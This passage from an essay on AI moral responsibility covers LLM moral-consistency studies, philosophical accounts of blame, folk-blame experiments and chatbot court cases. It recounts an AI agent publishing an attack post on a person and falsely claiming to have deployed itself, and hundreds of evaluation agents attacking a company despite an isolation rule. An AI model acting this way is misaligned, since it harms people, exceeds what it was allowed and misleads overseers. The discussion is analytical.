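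The second bias is harder to defend. Suppose someone is on an important call when a roommate needs help. Most of the models tended to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it, so no one could follow both answers. In the Reddit cases, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

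In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version without this extra training and one that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Training meant to make the model behave well therefore seems to have made its moral answers less consistent, though this comparison covers only one family of models.

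Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements, which had relied on one way of presenting the options, could not be upheld.

### Whether newer models have a stable view

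A model that answers inconsistently might have no moral view, or it might have a view that yes-or-no questions measure badly. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million questions. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, in 23 configurations, many of which differed in how much the model could reason before answering.

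The method compares two versions of a question, one asking whether the model approves of an action and the other whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the chance that the model favours the action in the first version, by answering "yes", and p₋ the chance that it favours the action in the second, by answering "no". Then:

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here z estimates the model's view of the action, and b measures how much the form of the question affects its answer. If a model favours an action 90 per cent of the time in the first version but 50 per cent in the second, both z and b are 0.4, which means it leans towards both the action and saying "yes".

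Huang also reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no", and so could divide b into the effect of the word and the effect of its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b averaged −0.91, close to the maximum possible bias towards "no". The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21, although Huang had fewer usable answers for this model than planned. Reasoning removed much of the bias.

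GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the same measure, scoring −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model favored the affirmative verdict without reasoning, scoring 0.42 out of 1. More reasoning reduced the score to 0.22.

Every configuration showed at least one bias of this kind, and newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning showed only small effects, but Huang could not tell whether it was truly resistant to wording or favored one answer so strongly in these dilemmas that wording had little chance to change it.

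Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify the replies. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5 per cent committed to one course of action. The decisions correlated well with separate ratings of the same actions, typically at 0.87. These models seem to have fairly stable views on the dilemmas, which the earlier tests partly hid. But the dilemmas were familiar ones that may have appeared in the models' training data. Even an email filter can be consistent, and Huang accepts that consistency does not establish moral competence.

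### Irrelevant stories and moral choices

Normative competence also requires that moral reasons guide what an agent does. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant text could affect a language model's moral choices by putting short stories before moral questions. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. Some of the choices were easy, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run accident.

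The researchers tested three small models with three or four billion adjustable numbers each, and OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1. In the easy cases, unpleasant stories reduced the chance that the small Llama model would follow the moral rule by over 30 per cent on average. But pleasant and neutral stories also reduced it, so much of this effect came from adding any story. In these cases, the largest average difference between the effects of unpleasant and neutral stories in any model was a little over 10 per cent. When the small Qwen model judged everyday actions, unpleasant stories raised the chance that it would call the actions wrong by over 15 per cent on average, compared with neutral ones. GPT-4.1's answers changed less, especially when it judged other people's behaviour.

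Such influences affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. We still treat people as moral agents despite these effects, so some sensitivity to irrelevant facts cannot rule out normative competence.

The small Qwen model's written reasoning was more worrying. After a story about an untidy roommate, it wrote that the user might be in a bad mood and that this might influence the decision. This reasoning was about what a person in that situation would probably do, but the question was what to do. There is a similar doubt about the prisoners who correctly sorted acts into wrong and not wrong, since they may only have known how other people classify those acts. Overall, reasoning reduced the effect of the stories but did not remove it.

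### Whether trained moral reasoning carries over to new cases

A model that has learned a moral principle should be able to apply it to cases it has not seen. An and Du (2026) tried to train this ability in *MoralReason*, using 680 difficult scenarios, each with two possible actions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned about each scenario from a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-based view, and chose the action that fitted each view. A utilitarian looks for the action that produces the most good, while a deontologist starts from duties and prohibitions.

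An and Du then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-3-4B, rewarding it for choosing the action that fitted a selected framework and for reasoning in that framework's terms. Its score on scenarios held back from training rose by 0.757 for the utilitarian framework and by 0.450 for the deontological one.

These gains show that the training affected more than the memorised examples, but they are easy to overestimate. The score compares the three frameworks through a formula that can magnify small differences, rather than just counting correct choices. If a model's raw scores for the frameworks are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the formula can turn the 0.6 into 0.36 or 0.99, depending on a setting that the experimenters choose.

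The new scenarios also came from the same collection as the old ones. In the evaluation set, the first of the two actions fitted the deontological framework 74.7 per cent of the time, so a program could match the framework that often by always choosing the first action. Someone who had learned a duty not to deceive should also recognise when it applies in a long exchange of emails where nobody has listed two options.

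The experiment also shows how directly trainers can select the principles a model applies, since An and Du could reward it for either utilitarian or deontological answers. Wolf doubted JoJo's responsibility because JoJo could not correct the values his father had given him. To show that a model was in a better position than JoJo, someone would have to find it recognizing a good reason against a principle its trainers had rewarded and rejecting the principle for that reason.

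### Beckers's definition of responsibility

Sander Beckers proposes a definition of responsibility that asks much less of a machine. As Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, explains, he wanted a definition that people could apply to current AI systems and that such systems could use when making decisions. He assumes that a system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. An agent that performs an action *a* is then responsible for an outcome *o* if two further conditions hold:

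1. The causal condition: the action caused the outcome.
2. The epistemic condition: by the agent's own estimate, some alternative action *a′* would have made the outcome less likely. It is also enough if *a′* would have left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that the agent would be the one to cause it.

In Beckers's notation, the first way to meet the epistemic condition is:

$$\Pr(O=o \mid [A \leftarrow a]) > \Pr(O=o \mid [A \leftarrow a'])$$

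The causal condition requires an action to be a necessary part of a set of facts that together guarantee the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such steps. It also requires an alternative action that would not have produced the outcome by the same route. Suppose two assassins shoot at a man, and the first bullet makes him collapse, so the second misses. Only the first assassin caused his death. The second is still to blame for trying to kill him, but is not responsible for his death.

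The second part of the epistemic condition deals with firing squads. A soldier who is certain that the other nine will shoot cannot make the prisoner's death less likely by refusing. But he can avoid being one of its causes, so he is responsible if he shoots.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the outcome's probability plus a weight α times the increase in the probability of causing it. For a soldier who is certain that his shot will be one of the causes, the first increase is 0 and the second is 1, so his degree of responsibility is α. Beckers does not fix the value of α, and how much people would blame such a soldier is also disputed.

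To meet the definition, a language-model agent would have to represent the actions open to it, the outcome, and how likely the outcome is under each action. In cases like the firing squad, it would also have to represent itself as one cause among several. The probabilities a language model computes for the next token are estimates of what text comes next, not of what will happen to a person. An investigator could ask the agent for its estimates, but would have to check that they stayed the same when the question was reworded and that they affected what the agent did.

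Suppose MJ Rathbun estimated that Shambaugh's reputation had a 60 per cent chance of suffering if the agent published the post and a 10 per cent chance if it didn't. If the post then damaged his reputation, the agent would be responsible under Beckers's definition, whether it had intended the damage or merely foreseen it.

But the agent would not need to represent the damage as bad to be responsible for it. A route planner that predicts one road will make the driver late, and chooses it to avoid a toll, could be responsible for the delay, and RP could likewise be responsible for his brother's distress. Beckers would accept this, because he treats responsibility as necessary for blame and does not claim that it is sufficient. His definition adds foresight to Floridi and Sanders's idea of being the source of a harm, but it does not require normative competence.

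Pettit and List's conditions for holding a group responsible come closer to requiring moral understanding, since they require moral judgement. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) applies these conditions to language models and concludes that AI systems do not meet them. Dai allows that a model choosing between two texts might face a morally significant choice and have some ability to judge it. She mainly doubts that the model has enough control, because it may represent one action as better without being able to take it. That is a good objection to holding many chatbots responsible, but MJ Rathbun could have deleted its post. The doubt in its case is whether judging the post to be cruel would have led it to do so.

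### Whether understanding harm requires feeling

Some philosophers think that moral agency requires consciousness, and that no test of behaviour could therefore settle the matter. Kenneth Einar Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), says that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules. He argues that each of these abilities requires inner experience, so a computer could be a moral agent only if it could be conscious.

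Carissa Véliz gives a more specific argument in *Moral zombies* (2021). In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically just like a person but feels nothing. Véliz imagines how such a being would stand morally and argues that algorithms are in a similar position. Her argument has roughly four steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, such as the fact that an action would hurt someone.
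2. Understanding that reason requires knowing what pain is like, and only a being that has felt pain can know this.
3. Treating it as a reason also requires valuing something, and a being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they cannot be moral agents.

The second step seems too strict if "pain" means physical pain. Some people are born unable to feel it, and they can still understand why they shouldn't break someone's arm. Véliz could reply that these people have been frightened, lonely or sad, and that this is enough for them to understand. The requirement would then be only that the agent has felt something bad. Feeling also cannot be sufficient, because psychopaths feel pain but may be unmoved by the pain they cause.

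The third step is more important. Véliz thinks that for an algorithm, values are at most a list of items with numbers for their importance. A critic could imagine an agent that gave up its goals whenever it learned that pursuing them would hurt someone, even in situations quite unlike its training. Such an agent would do much of what people mean by valuing others, but Véliz would still say that nothing mattered to it. There is no agreed test for whether an artificial system feels anything, so anyone who accepts her third step cannot show that a model is a moral agent by pointing to better results on moral tests.

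Ricardo Marquisio and Serrana Delgado, two Uruguayan legal theorists, argue in la diaria (2026) that AI cannot share in human agency because it has nothing to lose. They use the philosopher Street's account of loss as a gap between how the world is and how it should be from the point of view of someone who values things. Street connects valuing with emotions such as grief and fear, so this argument also depends on feeling. If an unmet goal were enough for a loss, MJ Rathbun would have suffered one when Shambaugh closed its request.

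Marquisio and Delgado asked Google's model Gemini whether it would feel any loss if someone hacked or deleted it, and it replied that it would experience nothing. This reply is weak evidence, and so would be a reply that it was terrified, because AI systems can make false claims about themselves. MJ Rathbun, for example, falsely claimed to have deployed itself.

### Companies and the purposes of blame

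People hold companies to account even though companies feel nothing. Defenders of artificial moral agency can therefore argue that if a lack of feeling does not exclude a company, it should not by itself exclude a computer. Anyone who agrees with Sepinwall that companies are not proper targets of blame can exclude both companies and computers, but for everyone else the argument is a fair challenge to Himma and Véliz.

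But the ferry company could understand its captains' letters because the people who opened them knew what drowning was. A language model's training text also comes from people who know what pain is, and it includes many of their moral judgements, so the model has something that a washing machine lacks. However, the company's managers could read a new letter and see what was at stake, and the people who wrote the training text are not there to do this for the model. It has to apply what they wrote by itself, and the tests so far give only modest evidence that it can do so reliably. The system still needs to understand moral reasons, even if the parity argument shows that it need not have feelings itself.

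Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe think this debate has stalled. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), they propose that philosophers stop arguing about the conditions for moral agency and ask how far people should include artificial systems in practices that normally assume it. The answer could differ between practices.

After a patient dies, a hospital may hold a meeting where staff explain their decisions, and someone may later apologise to the family. If a program helped to choose the treatment, including its explanation in the meeting could prevent another death, but having it apologise would probably insult the family.

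This proposal is useful because it makes people say what they want from holding a system responsible. But it only postpones questions about the system's abilities. The system's explanation is useful at the meeting only if it describes what actually led to the decision, and the family wants an apology from someone who understands what happened to them. A practice can fail because a participant lacks an ability it depends on, so people still have to settle whether the system has that particular ability.

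Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that people include in some practices but not others. Such a tool can pursue goals with some independence, but people set those goals and the conditions under which it works. Using the term does not imply that the system has human-like intentions or moral responsibility. The term suits MJ Rathbun quite well, and people who use it can still look for better evidence later.

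### Blaming a system that people can retrain, copy or reset

When people blame someone, they usually hope that the person will see what was wrong with the action, care about it and behave differently. Criticism can change what a language-model agent does. MJ Rathbun, for example, apologised after people objected. But the change lasts beyond the session only if the program saves the criticism.

Developers can make a more lasting change by retraining the model to favour answers that score well, much as MENACE's operator adds and removes beads. This can work whether or not the model understands why an answer scored badly. If a retrained model turned out to be responsive to moral reasons, that would be a reason to treat it differently from then on, but not to blame it for what it did before.

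Copying an AI agent creates a problem that does not arise for human wrongdoers. Suppose the operator had copied MJ Rathbun's files to nine other computers an hour after the attack. All ten agents would have the same record of publishing the attack and the same tendency to do something similar. Deleting one would leave nine, but deleting all ten would punish nine that did not exist at the time. If people only want to stop further attacks, they can delete or repair every copy without deciding which one was guilty.

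When a person repents, they usually remember what they did and become less likely to do it again. Resetting and retraining also separate these two things. If the operator restored the agent's files from the day before the attack, the agent would have no record of what it had done but would be just as likely to do it again. If the developers retrained the model and left the files alone, the agent might still have the record but no longer have the tendency. A man who took a pill to cure his cruelty would still remember his victims and could apologise to them. The retrained agent could produce an apology too, but it is unclear whether it would be taking responsibility for its own act or describing an entry in a file.

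Deterrence might work on an agent that feels nothing. An agent with a goal could avoid an action because it predicted that people would respond by switching it off, leaving the goal unmet. This would be useful, but it would not require the agent to understand why the action was wrong, just as a dog can avoid the sofa when its owner is at home without understanding that the sofa belongs to someone.

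Blame as protest is easier to defend. Talbert holds that a victim can have reason to protest even if the wrongdoer will never understand. Shambaugh used his posts to tell other people that he had been wronged, and this would have been worth doing whether or not the agent understood them. But Talbert also requires a wrongdoer who judges that the victim's interests do not matter, and nobody has shown that MJ Rathbun made such a judgement. Shaw and colleagues think it may be more productive to place moral responsibility on the designers, developers and users who decide how models respond and where people use them, and these people can understand a protest.

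The same questions arise when many agents act together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but this rule did not reliably control what they did. Some of the other 500 or so may have stayed out because they had no occasion to join, rather than because they recognised a moral reason not to. The 700 exchanged messages and attacked the same target, but to be a group agent they would also have needed judgements and goals that belonged to the group and continued to guide it. The three employees' decision about safety would guide their group in this way if they went on to spend the money.

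## Experiments on whom people blame: humans, companies and machines

People argued about MJ Rathbun online, and some took its side, without first settling whether it was a moral agent. Psychologists and philosophers study such judgements by giving people short stories, changing one detail, and asking what a character intended and how much blame it deserves. These experiments can show what leads people to attribute intent, but not who deserves blame. Some of the results raise problems for basing blame on intent.

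### Knobe's chairman

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about the chairman of a company. In the first, a vice-president proposes a programme that will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second version replaces "harm" with "help". Of those who read about harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally.

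Knobe then tested a military story on 42 more people. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends soldiers there, knowing that this will move them into the enemy's line of fire or out of it, depending on the version. In the first version, 77 per cent said he put them in the line of fire intentionally, while in the second, 30 per cent said he took them out intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise. Those who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional.

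The chairman has the same aim and the same indifference in both stories. He differs only in which effect he expects, and that seems to matter because one effect is bad. This would conflict with the standard account, in which an observer first works out what an agent wanted and believed, then concludes that it acted intentionally, and only then considers blame. If people decide what someone intended partly by judging how good or bad his action was, their belief that he acted intentionally is not independent evidence that he is open to blame. Anger about a death might lead jurors to conclude that a company or a program acted intentionally.

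Knobe's experiments do not show that moral judgement leads people to find intentions in something that has none. The chairman plainly intends something, since he starts the programme to make money, and participants were deciding which results of that intentional action to call intentional. The experiments do conflict with some philosophical accounts of intention. Anscombe held that the man at the pump who does not care about the poison does not poison the household intentionally, and most of Knobe's participants would probably have disagreed.

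Kirfel and Phillips (2022) list several competing explanations of the result, including one by the philosopher Edouard Machery (2008), who thinks people are responding to a trade-off. The chairman accepts a downside, the harm, to gain a benefit, and people regard downsides that someone knowingly accepts as intentional. Help is not a downside, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it. Machery tested this with a story about a man who wants the largest smoothie in a shop. When the man heard that it cost a dollar more than before, nearly everyone said he paid the extra dollar intentionally. When he heard that it came in a special cup, fewer than half said he got the cup intentionally. Paying an extra dollar isn't immoral, so moral judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

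Machery's account makes the attribution of intent seem more reasonable, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. The chairman says he does not care about the environment, so by his own standards the harm is not a cost. People who treat it as one must be relying on their own view of what should matter to him.

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman raised a different doubt. They suggested that people may call the harm intentional just to convey that the chairman is to blame, because calling it unintentional would sound like an excuse. Knobe replied that they do not dispute his finding about how people ordinarily use the word "intentional". If Adams and Steadman are right, moral judgement affects how people use the word but may not be part of the concept of intention. That distinction would be of little help to a court, which has to rely on what witnesses and jurors mean by the word.

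### Replications in Germany, Iran and elsewhere

Other researchers have repeated the chairman experiment many times. FORRT's catalogue entry on the study, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists two successful replications. In one of them, *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues repeated 28 experiments with participants from 36 countries and territories. The difference between the harm and help stories had an effect size of 1.75, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's original.

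Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional and 7.5 per cent called the help intentional, a wider gap than in the park. On a blame scale from 1 (none) to 6 (most severe), people who said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally gave him an average of 5.3, and those who said he had not gave him 3.7. So people blame someone more when they think he caused harm intentionally, but they still blame him when they think he didn't.

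First-generation immigrants in the German sample called the harm intentional less often than native Germans did, and the help intentional more often. After allowing for other differences, Schmidt-Petri and colleagues estimated that the gap between the two was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans. They found no significant difference for second-generation immigrants. Because they tested many characteristics without firm predictions, some of the differences they found may be due to chance, but this one could mean that upbringing or language affects how people use the word "intentionally".

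One study failed to find the effect. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, wrote 16 scenarios, half about harm and half about help, and gave each to 26 Iranian university students. The students did not attribute intention more to harm than to help in any of them. Groups of 26 are small but would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as Knobe's. A more serious problem is that both the stories and the country differed from Knobe's, so nobody can tell which was responsible for the different result. Researchers could find out by giving the original story to Iranians and the new ones to Germans.

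### Which minds people think can plan or feel

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner surveyed 2,399 participants about characters whose minds are less certain than the chairman's. The 13 characters included a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Participants compared two characters at a time, judging, for example, which was more able to feel pain or to make plans.

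The survey covered 18 abilities, and the answers varied along two main dimensions. The researchers called one "experience", which includes the ability to feel hunger, fear, pain and joy. They called the other "agency", which includes self-control, memory, planning and telling right from wrong. People rated adults high on both, babies high on experience but low on agency, and God high on agency but low on experience.

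The survey also asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death, and which it would be more painful to harm. Deserving punishment correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22), while reluctance to harm correlated weakly with agency (0.26) and strongly with experience (0.85). This suggests that ordinary people draw something like the distinction between moral agents and moral patients without having studied philosophy. But "agency" in the survey includes telling right from wrong, so it covers part of normative competence as well as the ability to act for a reason. Its correlation with punishment is therefore not evidence that people think acting intentionally is enough to deserve punishment.

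The robot scored very low on experience, but Stuart and Kneer (2021) note in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that it ranked above chimpanzees, dogs, babies and frogs on agency. If people punish according to agency, they might consider a robot open to blame while thinking that it feels nothing, which Himma and Véliz would call a mistake. But survey respondents only made comparisons, so they could rate a robot better at planning than a frog without believing that it really plans.

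People may also be less sure that language models feel nothing. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans, and most thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. People who used it more often were more inclined to think so.

Participants in all these studies may use "responsible" to mean that someone deserves blame or only that they caused the harm. Klein and colleagues also repeated an experiment with two stories, one in which a man knocks over a tray of glasses and hurts a baby, and one in which the baby does it and hurts the man. On a seven-point scale of responsibility, 8,002 participants gave the man an average of 5.4 and the baby 3.8. Many participants probably meant only that the baby had caused the accident, since 3.8 would be surprisingly high if it meant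 that the baby deserved blame. Floridi and Sanders mean the same thing when they call an agent the source of a harm.

### Robots that decide whom to save

Bertram Malle and colleagues asked directly about blame in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015). In their story, a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Participants considered it less wrong for the robot than for the man to divert the train. They also blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing and letting the four die.

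In a follow-up the next year, Malle's team compared a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot with wheels and an AI in a box. Participants judged the actions of all four equally wrong. They blamed the humanoid robot about as much as the human, but blamed the other two machines more for failing to save the larger number of people. So people expected the machines that looked least human to save more lives, and had less sympathy for them when they did not.

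According to Stuart and Kneer, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants across several of these experiments were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral rule. Philosophers who called the idea absurd had expected far fewer, though a large minority of participants did reject it. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), Takanori Komatsu, Malle and Matthias Scheutz put similar dilemmas to American and Japanese participants, and both groups tended to blame a robot more than a human for failing to act.

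Outside rescue dilemmas, the evidence is mixed. Stuart and Kneer describe experiments in which people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident, and others in which people found an AI system less at fault than a person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated in hiring than when a person did, largely because they thought the algorithm wasn't motivated by prejudice. Participants were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable. Strawson would have expected the weaker outrage, since he thought people resent the attitude behind an injury. The reluctance to hold the company liable is more troubling, because the company had chosen the algorithm and the harm to the applicants was the same.

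### The same pollution by an employee, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer gave 513 Americans versions of a story in which Jarvis manages a farming firm's potato fields. Jarvis is a human employee in one version, a subcontracting company in another, and "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions" in a third. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and either knows this or does not. Then either the season is dry and many people fall ill, or rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

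These choices make 12 versions, and each participant read one. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether Jarvis knew he would pollute the water and whether he wanted to. The wording changed to suit a company or a robot. Stuart and Kneer did not ask whether Jarvis intended the pollution. This matters because most people said that Knobe's chairman, who knew about the harm but did not want it for its own sake, caused it intentionally.

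People's judgments of wrongness and blame depended far more on whether Jarvis knew about the danger than on any other factor. They judged the act about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. They blamed the company almost exactly as much as the employee, despite Velasquez's objection that a company has no mind of its own, and blamed the robot somewhat less in most versions. They attributed knowledge to all three agents to a similar degree, and on average they doubted that any of them wanted to pollute the water.

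To check whether people were speaking loosely, Stuart and Kneer also asked participants how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" in quotation marks, that he had information and that he was aware. Participants did not prefer the weaker wordings for the robot, as they should have if they thought a robot could know things only in a manner of speaking. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people literally attribute knowledge to robots, and that this is probably an error. On their account, people find it useful to treat a robot as pursuing goals, go on to attribute full mental states to it, and then blame it.

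But the story had already told participants that the robot "knows this" and makes its own decisions, so those who agreed that it knew may just have read the story accurately. Participants could also accept all four wordings at once, because anyone who knows something presumably has information about it. A stronger test would describe what the robot detected and did without using the words "know" or "decide", then check whether participants used those words themselves.

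Stuart and Kneer were surprised to find that people blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when rain prevented any harm. They suggest that after a real injury, people look for a human who can answer for it and so are less willing to blame a machine. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, and the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew of the danger and not quite significant when it did not. They also point out that, if the result is real, a machine trained on people's judgments of its conduct could learn to favour harmful outcomes because it received less blame for them.

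### Blaming AI for one's own wrongs

Most participants in these experiments were judging strangers. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked whether people judge differently when they imagine themselves as the wrongdoer. In their first study, 391 Americans read about a Tesla that hit a pedestrian after its owner had chosen an "Assertive" driving style. The owner was either the participant or someone called Alex. On a scale from −50 (very bad, a lot of blame) to 50 (very good, a lot of praise), people gave themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0. They also rated the car as having slightly more of a mind of its own when it was theirs (3.9 out of 7) than when it was Alex's (3.5).

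Those differences are small, but the second study, with 587 Americans, found larger ones. Either the participant or a stranger called Riley had ten dollars to share with someone else, asked an AI adviser called Delphi about keeping eight, and then kept eight. These were the average judgements.

| Delphi's verdict on keeping eight dollars | Judging oneself | Judging Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
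| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

When Delphi approved, people judged themselves much more gently than Riley. They accepted the AI's approval as a partial excuse for their own selfishness but not for Riley's, and even judged Riley more harshly. When Delphi disapproved, they were harder on themselves than on Riley.

A third study, with 281 people, found a similar pattern between groups. Participants judged someone of their own gender about seven points more gently than someone of the other gender when Delphi had approved the selfish split. They did not favour their own gender when the person had decided without an AI.

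Dong and Bocian conclude that people hold AI more responsible for their own wrongs than for other people's. The evidence is indirect. In the first study they measured how much of a mind people saw in the car, and in the second they varied the advice and inferred that approval let people pass on some responsibility. No participant had actually hit a pedestrian or cheated anyone. Still, such approval would be easy to get in real life, because changing a capital letter in the question could reverse Delphi's verdict.

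In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the dice rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. No more than about 16 per cent were honest when they could have a machine report the rolls and tell it how far to favour profit over accuracy, without having to tell it to lie. People also wrote instructions for language models or human assistants. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but the models were far more likely to follow instructions to cheat.

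This study measured what people did, not whom they blamed. But it suggests why a vague goal appeals to someone who wants a dishonest result. MJ Rathbun's operator may well have been telling the truth when they denied ordering the attack, but an operator with something to hide would be expected to say the same. The people in Dong and Bocian's studies would probably have found such a denial more convincing from themselves than from a stranger.

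### Coeckelbergh on appearance

In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2009) thinks that philosophers should pay more attention to how machines appear to people. He objects that the standard account makes responsibility depend on mental states and freedom, which people cannot inspect even in one another. In everyday life, people go by how someone looks, speaks and behaves. He argues that courts do the same, because a judge can reconstruct what a defendant was thinking only from appearances.

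He therefore proposes that people may attribute "virtual" agency and responsibility to a machine to the extent that it seems similar to a human. His proposal is narrower than Floridi and Sanders's. A speed bump changes how people drive but doesn't seem to them like someone acting, whereas a humanoid robot might. He leaves open whether the robot really is a moral agent.

Coeckelbergh is right that people have to start from appearances, and the experiments on robots support his description of what people do. But the judges in *RP* treated appearances only as evidence of what the boy understood, and such evidence can mislead. The sow executed at Falaise wore a man's clothes, which made her look more like a human offender without giving her any more understanding.

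How people see a machine is also easy to change. Stuart and Kneer cite experiments in which people blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail through lack of effort rather than lack of ability, and attributed more of a mind to an AI system after reading about its algorithm. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found that people divided responsibility between a driver and a car's warning system if the system used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, even though they regarded both as mere tools. A manufacturer could take advantage of this by giving a product a face and a name, or by advertising its intelligence. If people then blamed the product more, they might blame the manufacturer less, as happened in earlier research that Stuart and Kneer cite.

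Coeckelbergh can reply that some perceptions are better than others, as he says about reconstructing a crime. But he then needs a standard for judging which are better. If a perception is better because it matches what the machine can actually understand and control, the machine's abilities matter after all, and its appearance is only evidence of those abilities.

He also holds that virtual responsibility should lead only to virtual blame, never to real blame. This protects a machine from punishment it could not deserve, if a machine can be punished at all. It offers less protection to the pedestrian in Dong and Bocian's story, because a driver who blames his car only virtually may still blame himself less.

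## Courts and legislatures: attributing intent to machines without making them persons

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death. The chatbot suggested he could apply for the reduction after his trip. Air Canada did not allow this and refused to refund the difference. Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia, where the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

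Christopher Rivers decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for the Civil Resolution Tribunal. He took the airline to be arguing, in effect, that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page, as quoted in the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

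Rivers found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so he did not have to ask whether the chatbot meant to mislead anyone. The decision is a weak precedent, since Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. McCarthy Tétrault suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the system. The comparison with a static page also works only because a page could have made the same false statement. A page cannot bargain, so courts need another approach when programs make contracts with each other.

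### A contract between two trading programs

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned trades that no human knew about until they were over. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with its own software. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell. That program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and the number of offers gradually fell.

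On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, one of the currencies, might be unable to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's software had offers to sell at about ten bitcoins per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, and it sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

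Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written a price of ten bitcoins into the software long before. The program needed a price even when the exchange had hardly any offers, and he chose one that would protect the company if a trade went through.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. A court can set a contract aside if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew about the mistake. But neither side knew these contracts were being made, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

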